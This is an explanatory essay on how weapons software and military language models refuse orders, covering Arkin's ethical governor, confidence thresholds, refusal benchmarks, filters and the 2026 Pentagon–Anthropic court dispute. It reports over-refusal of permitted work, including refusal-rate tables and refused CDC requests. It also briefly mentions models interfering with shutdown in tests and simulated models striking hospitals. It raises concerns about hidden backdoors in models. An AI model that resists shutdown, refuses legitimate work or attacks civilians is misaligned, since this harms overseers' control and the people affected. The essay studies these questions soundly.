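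An army could also keep a simple abort channel working after the video fails. A stop command is only a few bytes long, and a transmitter can repeat it slowly and at high power, so it can get through jamming that would block live video. An observer on a hill or a second drone could tell the operator that civilians had arrived. The receiver adds cost and gives the enemy something to attack, but it seems worth including in a weapon that may search for half an hour.

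In researchers' tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a reason to wire the abort command directly to the fuze or motor rather than through the model. If every communication link to the weapon is lost, only software already on board can call off the strike, and it has to recognise an ambulance, for example, without the operator's help.

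## How an AI component refuses a command

Software can refuse an order to strike in four main ways. It can reject an order that breaks written rules, or not act when its interpretation of sensor data is too uncertain. A language model can refuse because of its training. A separate program can also block a request before it reaches the model, or block the model's answer.

Suppose a headquarters orders a strike on a truck parked beside a clinic. From the air, a truck carrying ammunition may look identical to a clinic truck delivering medicine. If the truck is carrying ammunition, it is a military target and the order may be lawful. The clinic next door does not automatically protect it, but Article 57 still requires the attacker to take precautions and avoid excessive harm to the patients. If the truck belongs to the clinic and is delivering medicine, the order is unlawful whatever weapon the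 attacker chooses.

A component that refuses this order is working as its makers designed it to, so there is no fault to repair that would let the strike go ahead.

### Written rules and the ethical governor

The most fully worked-out design for coded constraints is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built as a prototype with US Army funding. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that it is generally credited as the first working program to reason explicitly about ethics. Arkin's team named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits.

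The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It receives the proposed attack, the objects the sensors have identified, the certainty of each identification, and outside intelligence. It turns these into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". It then compares the statements with a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The prohibitions come mainly from the law of war and apply on every mission. The obligations come from the rules of engagement, a force's orders on when it may fire, and change from mission to mission.

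An attack has to pass four tests. The sensors must have identified the target with enough certainty. No prohibition can apply. At least one obligation must apply, because Arkin's team thought a robot should kill only when its mission requires it, even if the law would permit more. Finally, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, and the target's importance, which people rate from 1 to 5, must justify that harm. In the prototype, a target rated 2 could justify low collateral damage but not medium. If the attack fails a test, the governor suppresses it and the aircraft carries on with its mission. If a constraint blocked the attack, the operator learns which one.

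One of the team's simulations closely resembled the clinic case. A drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a taxi on a third. The governor rejected release positions from which the bomb would damage either building, and found one that spared both. It then allowed the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

With an accurate map, the governor would identify the clinic and search for a way to hit the truck without damaging the clinic. But it would miss a clinic that had opened in a private house the week before. It would also approve an attack on the medicine truck if the sensors had labelled it an ammunition truck. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this objection to the whole design, pointing out that even people struggle to make such distinctions when fighters wear no uniform. Arkin's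 team did not claim to have solved this problem, but assumed that accurate identification would eventually be possible and designed the governor to act on it.

The governor's ability to separate lawful orders from unlawful ones also depends on how accurately its map, sensors and users describe the situation. In the prototype, a rating of 5 made even high collateral damage acceptable, so an officer who gave every truck a 5 would have removed that limit, though the ban on damaging hospitals would still have applied. A cruder rule, such as a ban on any strike within 200 metres of a clinic, is easier to program and check, but it would block the strikes on both trucks.

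### Overriding the governor

The operator can overrule the governor in either direction, but stopping an attack is easier than forcing one. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a system in which an operator acting alone can immediately stop an approved attack. Firing after the governor has refused requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read an explanation of each constraint the attack would violate and tick off each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

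In their view, an override turns the robot from an autonomous system into an extension of the soldier, who accepts full responsibility for what it does. They also thought it might be wise to leave out the override to fire, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

The paper's table of outcomes treats the override as a single signal that reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an approved attack. An ambulance then arrives, so the governor withdraws its approval. If the override is still active, it will reverse that decision too and enable the weapon. A system built for real use would need separate controls for stopping and firing.

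No public evidence shows that any armed force has fielded the governor. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that he had received little feedback from the Pentagon and did not know whether it meant to use the design. His group later adapted the governor to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes related approaches that other machine ethics researchers have since developed. Some simulate the likely results of an action before allowing it, some use formal methods to verify a governor's decisions, and the most recent combine learned estimates of risk with written rules. A better simulation could reduce the harm to the clinic, but only if its data included the clinic.

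### Holding back when unsure

A recognition model gives a score to each of its labels, such as "truck" or "tank". Its developers can set a threshold and have the model withhold a label if the highest score is below that threshold. The weapon then does not attack, or asks its operator. Arkin's first test, for the certainty of identification, works this way. A threshold is also a rule, so a weapon that does not attack because of one has refused, even if its camera and computer are working perfectly.

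The theory goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) treats as the classical starting point. Chow's paper shows that the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the penalty is zero for a correct strike, *E* for a strike on the wrong object and *H* for holding back. If the model is right with probability *p*, attacking has an expected penalty of (1 − *p*) × *E*. Attacking is better only if this is less than *H*, which means *p* must be greater than 1 − *H*/*E*. If hitting the wrong vehicle is 20 times as bad as letting the right one go, the threshold should be 95 per cent, and if it is 100 times as bad, 99 per cent. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and a commander under fire would probably choose a lower one than a lawyer in the capital.

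In the example of the truck beside the clinic, a threshold can help if dust or a tree hides part of the truck. It cannot account for the clinic unless the developers have also trained the model to look for clinics. A score of 97 per cent for "truck" does not show whether the truck is carrying shells or bandages. A threshold alone therefore cannot distinguish a lawful order from an unlawful one, but it can prevent some cases of mistaken identity if the model's score is low when the model is wrong.

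A confidence threshold often fails in the conditions where it matters most. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that a threshold works poorly if the scores do not match the model's real accuracy, and that scores can become unreliable when the data differ from the training examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models that interpret satellite images. On clean images, low scores were a useful warning of errors. But as the researchers degraded the images with effects such as cloud and motion blur, the benefit of discarding the least confident tenth of the answers gradually disappeared. For the most overconfident models, discarding those answers made the remaining ones less accurate. The models made their mistakes with high confidence, so the threshold did not catch them.

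A model can also give a high score to a kind of object that was not in its training data. The scores only compare the labels it was trained on, and one of those may fit the object much better than the others. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), a classifier tested on bird photographs wrongly accepted about 16 per cent of unfamiliar birds as species it had been trained on. Among the unfamiliar birds it scored at 90 per cent or more, it accepted 44 per cent. A weapon's model could similarly mistake a local ambulance for the military van it resembles, and raising the threshold would not reliably prevent this.

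### Where armies use language models

Coded constraints and thresholds can run on a small computer inside a munition, but militaries mostly use large language models in headquarters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that supports decisions from AI that controls weapons. It places language models in the first group, where they draft reports and briefings and let users query a system's intelligence data in plain English.

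In the United States, the work has moved from summarising intelligence towards planning and targeting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists contracts for this, including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted to suggest courses of action, and Thunderforge, a pilot project to draft and rehearse plans for American commands in the Pacific and Europe. By July 2025 the Pentagon had also signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems that could support planning and targeting.

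Language models inside weapons are much harder to find. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of military AI systems, based on public information up to 2024. The table lists Defense Llama and a Chinese model, ChatBIT, under command and control, but mentions no language model in any of its 19 drones, vehicles and vessels. The table is two years old and armies may have secret projects, but there are practical reasons to expect few weapons to contain language models.

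Speed is one obstacle to using language models in the field. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three small language models on a gaming laptop, as a stand-in for the hardware a unit might carry. The models took between 17 and 31 seconds on average to reach a tactical decision, and the limit was five seconds. Compressing the models made them faster but also much worse at following the law. Llama-3.2-3B gave a lawful recommendation in 31 per cent of the situations that tested this, and in only 7.5 per cent after the heaviest compression. Better chips will shorten the delay, but a drone that only has to keep a truck in the centre of its camera image does not need a language model.

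The language model would therefore receive information about the truck and the clinic as text. An officer might ask it to rank targets, draft the strike order or estimate the harm to civilians. If it refuses, the officer loses some time and possibly some useful advice, but can still write the order without it.

### Refusal learned in training

Developers train a language model to decline certain requests by showing it examples and rewarding the responses they want. The model then tends to refuse new requests that resemble the ones it learned to decline. It may refuse outright or give an answer too general to be useful. An officer has no list of rules to inspect, and it is hard to predict which wording in a conversation will trigger a refusal.

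If the officer's request mentions the clinic, a capable model may ask what the truck is carrying, point out the risk to the patients and suggest a smaller warhead or a later hour. This is closer to legal reasoning than applying a threshold is. If the request leaves out the clinic, the model may have no reason to object. A model trained to avoid the subject of killing may refuse to help with either truck.

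The highest measured refusal rates come from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, so they have an interest in showing that civilian models refuse too much. US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

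| Model | Refused | Deflected | Blank | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 66.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

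The veterans deliberately chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so GPT 5.2 would not necessarily refuse 95 per cent of a headquarters' daily work. When other AI models wrote 1,500 variations on the questions, GPT 5.2 refused 80.5 per cent and DeepSeek R1 8.9 per cent. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so the test is better evidence of how the models compare than of how often any of them would refuse in practice.

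EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tuned for military use, refused almost exactly as often as the original. Presumably the tuning added military knowledge without changing the model's trained refusals. EdgeRunner Medium, built on a model from the French developer Mistral, refused only 33.8 per cent of the time. The researchers did not report a result for the original Mistral model, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from the tuning. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also deliberately weaken its trained refusals, so these refusals are a poor restraint on an army that runs its own copy.

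*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Most of the models refused none of them, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 per cent of these questions and 25.8 per cent of the veterans', while GPT-5 Mini refused none of these and 94.7 per cent of the veterans'. The most likely explanation is that Johns and colleagues asked what the rules say and had checked the wording for violence, whereas the veterans asked for the kind of help that models learn to withhold.

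Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to make some models refuse, although the questions were about when soldiers may lawfully fire. One Chinese model, Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused questions about the law of neutrality. Johns and colleagues warn that refusals can cluster around urgent subjects, such as when a unit may open fire or how it should treat detainees.

### Refusing often and obeying the law

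Li and colleagues measured both refusals and legal compliance. They took 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and asked nine models what to do. GPT-5.4 Pro refused most often, at 18.4 per cent, and the small Qwen3.5-4B least often, at 0.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent and gave lawful recommendations most often, in 92 per cent of the situations that tested legal compliance. The three small models did so in only 31 to 38.5 per cent, and frequently approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have special protection. Such a model, if asked about the truck, might ignore the clinic even if the officer had described it.

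Li and colleagues conclude that refusal is "completely decoupled" from compliance. Their figures don't quite support this, since the three models that refused most often also complied best. These were the large commercial models, so more careful training may explain both results. The scenarios the models refused are stronger evidence. All three commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet Union, although the violence and the legal dilemmas were similar. This suggests that the refusals depended more on the political sensitivity of the subject than on the legality of the act. The compliance scores also need some caution, because all three models that did the grading were among the nine tested.

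Models that do not refuse can choose to attack civilian targets. Drinkall had three older models play out 90 simulated crises, with each model controlling six countries and choosing from a menu of actions that included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Listing hospitals as targets makes such choices more likely, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game. But a headquarters could not assume that a model that sometimes refuses lawful strikes would also refuse unlawful ones.

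### Separate filters

A filter is a program outside the model that checks the request, the draft answer or both. It may search for particular words, or it may be a second model trained to recognise forbidden subjects. If it detects either, it can block the text, return an error or refer the matter to a person.

FitzGerald and colleagues think filters probably caused the blank answers in their test, which made up 12.8 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results. They counted these answers separately because a filter is much easier to change or remove than a trained refusal. Whoever runs the service normally controls the filter. In a cloud deployment that may be the supplier, which can tighten the filter overnight without retraining the model. A buyer that runs the model on its own computers can usually choose its own filter or have none.

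To the officer, a blank answer looks just like a network fault. Researchers also have trouble telling refusals from failures. Johns and colleagues counted any response other than A, B or C as a refusal, so their total would have included garbled answers as well as principled refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues used a separate category for answers in which a model said it lacked the necessary information. A military user would need similar labels on the screen to know whether to call a technician about a broken connection or perhaps a lawyer about a refusal.

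A keyword filter can't separate lawful orders from unlawful ones, because the same words appear in both. A filter that looked for "strike" and "clinic" in the same message would block the order to attack the truck, but it would also block an officer's question about how to carry out the strike without hurting anyone in the clinic. If the order gave only map coordinates, the filter would let it through.

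Johns and colleagues propose a more useful filter, a separate checker that compares a model's answer with military rules and sends doubtful cases to a human. Given the target file and a current map, the checker might flag that a draft order omits the clinic. It would still depend on someone having recorded what was in the truck.

### What a usage policy does

An AI company's usage policy is a use restriction, so it can't by itself prevent anyone from using a model. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have all removed bans on military use from their policies, and dates the changes to 2024. GPT 5.2, which OpenAI released later, still refused nearly all of the veterans' questions, because changing the usage policy does not retrain the model.

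If a company's policy forbids using its model to select targets, but the model will rank trucks when an officer asks it to, the ban has no effect until the company finds out and acts, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. The policy still matters because it gives the company grounds to cut the customer off. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over terms of this kind in early 2026.

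## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude language models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of how the relationship broke down is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. She ruled for Anthropic, but the government had not disputed most of the facts she set out.

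Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military users than for the public. It allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and develop weapons, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The policy excluded two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic made the first exclusion because it thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. It made the second partly because it thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of people's location records, and a model could turn them into a file on each person.

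### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

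The contract term determines who decides whether the department can use Claude for autonomous warfare. If the contract excludes that use, the department needs Anthropic's agreement. If it allows any lawful use, the department needs only its own lawyers' opinion that the use is legal. The department can also rewrite Directive 3000.09, its own policy requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment".

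The private talks were polite. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft clauses with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from December to early March. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

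Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Judge Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

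Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, a ban that government lawyers later admitted had no basis in statute. He made the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

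### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael had set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. His most alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits.

Microsoft cut off part of Unit 8200's service, and Musk reportedly ordered the Starlink outage near Kherson, but Microsoft and SpaceX were running those services themselves. National security agencies use a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, and Anthropic's part in deploying it ends when it hands the finished model to the department or a contractor. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot then access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. A deployed model cannot change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic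 has to train a replacement, which the department tests and approves before use.

Users access Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and cloud providers help test it. If any outside company could suddenly cut off the service, it would presumably be one of those providers.

The public version of Claude is restricted by its training, a usage policy and live safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov's live safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is purely contractual. If an officer had used Claude Gov to help run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic could have sued or refused to supply the next model, but only after finding out, probably from a leak.

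The government gradually gave up this part of its case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that Anthropic's access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

The remaining concern was about hidden limits. Michael had called Claude a "black box" that might contain biases or backdoors, and the lawyers now argued that Anthropic could "poison" a future version. This concern is harder to dismiss than the supposed off switch, because trained refusals are hard to find by inspection. The department tests each model on prompts like those its staff will use. It offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden limit, though they could, because no test covers every wording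 of a request. But this applies to any company's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box AI.

### A phone call, a question and some refusals

Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

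If Michael's account is accurate, he had reason to object, because an officer facing incoming missiles cannot stop to phone a software company. But without the call, the contract would have forbidden the use, so Anthropic may have thought it was offering flexibility.

Another complaint concerned an unnamed Anthropic executive who had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The evidence before Judge Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morals. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it. Michael wrote in his own memo that the existing contract clearly permitted the use.

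The appeals court in Washington took the episode more seriously. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the judges relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. That evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance. People may have retold the executive's question as an objection.

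The Pentagon's best evidence was that Claude had refused government work. In 2025 the commercial version declined some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, presumably because questions about dangerous germs looked like requests for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appeal record, Claude had also refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence.

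These refusals were real, and they fit the results of the veterans' test, but they look like the over-caution of a model built for the public. None of them seems to have come from the two limits in the contract, and accepting "all lawful uses" would not have prevented them. Anthropic responded by building Claude Gov for this kind of work. The company's head of public sector declared that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude Gov's performance, and no one contradicted this.

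### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which Congress wrote mainly with foreign saboteurs in mind. Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted before the rulings that no court had interpreted either law and that no American company was known to have received such a designation. Challenges to a designation under the newer law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

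| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld, 2 to 1 (25 September) |

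Judge Lin held that the first law is aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had argued openly about the terms of a contract. In her view, the company differed from other software suppliers only because it had asked the department questions and explained its refusal in public. She thought Hegseth could not treat a supplier as an adversary for being stubborn.

She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth had signed statements to that effect, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

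Finally, Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The main evidence was what officials had said. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the two limits for about two years without calling them a security risk, and had given Anthropic top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

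The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

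Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. His argument depends on the word "manipulate", which he read to mean "arrange, operate, or control", with no suggestion of bad intent. On that reading, Anthropic controls how Claude works by training it to decline certain tasks, and Claude denies its user a function when it declines one. Katsas therefore held that the second law covered Anthropic, even though he accepted that the company had "noble intentions". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes him as asking what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons.

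Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model, which rules out remote disablement. This did not matter to the majority's reasoning, because the majority was worried about refusal, which a company can train into a model before delivery. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

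The technical point is sound, but there is little evidence for the fear. The refusals in the record came from a general caution about subjects such as disease and violence, and Anthropic had been relaxing that caution for government users. The department tests every new model and can reject one that refuses too much. Language models are also used mostly in headquarters, so a refusal would more likely delay a report than stop a missile. According to Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, not how likely any of this was, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

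They also disagreed with Judge Lin about the motive, and thought the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term. The department had put up with years of the company's advocacy and had kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits on AI. Michael's friendly email of 4 March fits this view fairly well, but his memo of 2 March, which called Anthropic a "hostile party", fits it much less well. Judge Lin was also examining the angry posts by Trump and Hegseth as government actions in their own right, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the second law.

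The department had also failed to give Anthropic the advance notice that the second law requires. The majority called this a harmless error, since notice would not have changed Hegseth's mind. It accepted that he could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing. In her dissent she applied the common rule that a general phrase at the end of a statutory list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. The phrase "or otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

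She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor whose terms the Secretary dislikes must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. This must be a mistake, because she argues the opposite in the passages that MeriTalk quotes.

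Her reading seems the better one. On the majority's view, the words about sabotage and malice add almost nothing, because almost anything a saboteur does to a product also "manipulates" it. National Law Review points out that the ruling could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or one that can send out updates. Most modern software suppliers can do at least one of these. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other, and may have intended the difference. But "any person" widens the group of people who might pose a risk without settling what they must do to pose one.

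For now, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the second law, but Judge Lin has permanently blocked the designation under the first law and related action by other agencies (Mondaq). As of 19 October, the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet ruled on the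 request.

The government has kept working with the company. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed with Amodei how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Judge Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

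OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its models would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The weapons clause it published applies where law or department policy already requires human control, so it seems to add little to the department's own rules. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

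OpenAI relied more on technical control. It would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic doubted that the cloud requirement would achieve much, and in a leaked internal memo Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just taken the business from Anthropic.

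If OpenAI's arrangement works as the company described, OpenAI has more power to stop the military than Anthropic had. OpenAI can change a filter that checks requests as they arrive, whereas Anthropic had a contractual promise and could not see whether the department was keeping it. The Pentagon thus expelled the supplier with the stricter contract and signed with the one that kept more control over the running system. This suggests that the department cared most about the principle that a company should not write limits into the contract. White House policy has since moved towards also addressing the practical risk that a supplier could block military AI. Its June 2026 memorandum against suppliers having that ability seems hard to reconcile with a filter that OpenAI controls.

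Google and xAI also signed Pentagon contracts in 2025, and Hegseth's January instruction applies to any contract for AI services. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had not raised similar concerns, but some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Groups of former judges, former service secretaries and retired officers also filed in support of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit.

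### The best case for each side

AFPI's Joel Thayer put the Pentagon's argument well: a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not Anthropic's management.

The Pentagon also has a practical reason to reject suppliers' limits, because it buys software from thousands of companies and officers could not keep track of a separate list of forbidden uses for each. The limits can also be vague. A ship's automatic defences against missiles might count as lethal autonomous warfare if a pilot is flying one of the attacking aircraft. Someone would have to decide whether they did, possibly during a battle, and the department did not want to discuss that with a supplier. Ukraine has had to guess at SpaceX's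 rules during a war, with results bad enough to make any defence ministry cautious.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its product. Aircraft makers tell air forces how much weight a wing can bear without being accused of claiming a veto. In January, Amodei told the department that the limits came from knowing how Claude fails and were not meant to second-guess the department's military expertise. Anthropic had also offered to leave quietly, so the department could have bought unrestricted AI from another company without calling Anthropic a security risk.

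The comparison with the aircraft maker works better for weapons than for surveillance. If Claude became reliable enough to choose targets, Anthropic's stated objection to that use would largely disappear, but a more capable model would strengthen its political objection to mass surveillance. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is an honest reason but not an engineering one. A supplier may hold such values, and the Pentagon is entitled to buy elsewhere because of them.

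The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News. If so, the two limits would have barely restricted it in practice, and the dispute was about who had the right to set them. Neither court ruled on whether the two uses should be allowed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should decide this. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, whereas Anthropic's limits stopped applying when the Pentagon switched suppliers.

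## Should a weapon be able to refuse an order?

If Congress did pass such a statute, it could just forbid officers to order certain attacks, as the law of war already does, or it could also require weapons to refuse those orders. People who want weapons to refuse usually start from the law for human soldiers. A soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order, and such refusals have sometimes stopped massacres and coups. If weapons that always obey replace the soldiers, nobody will be left in the soldier's position to refuse. Designers should therefore, on this argument, build at least part of the soldier's duty into the weapon.

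Armed forces have often wanted weapons that always obey. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command said in 2005 that robots "don't forget their orders", a remark that *Warfare* (2026) quotes to explain the military appeal of autonomous weapons. Amnesty International, by contrast, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot "refuse an illegal order", as Holland Michel notes in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*.

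### The soldier's duty

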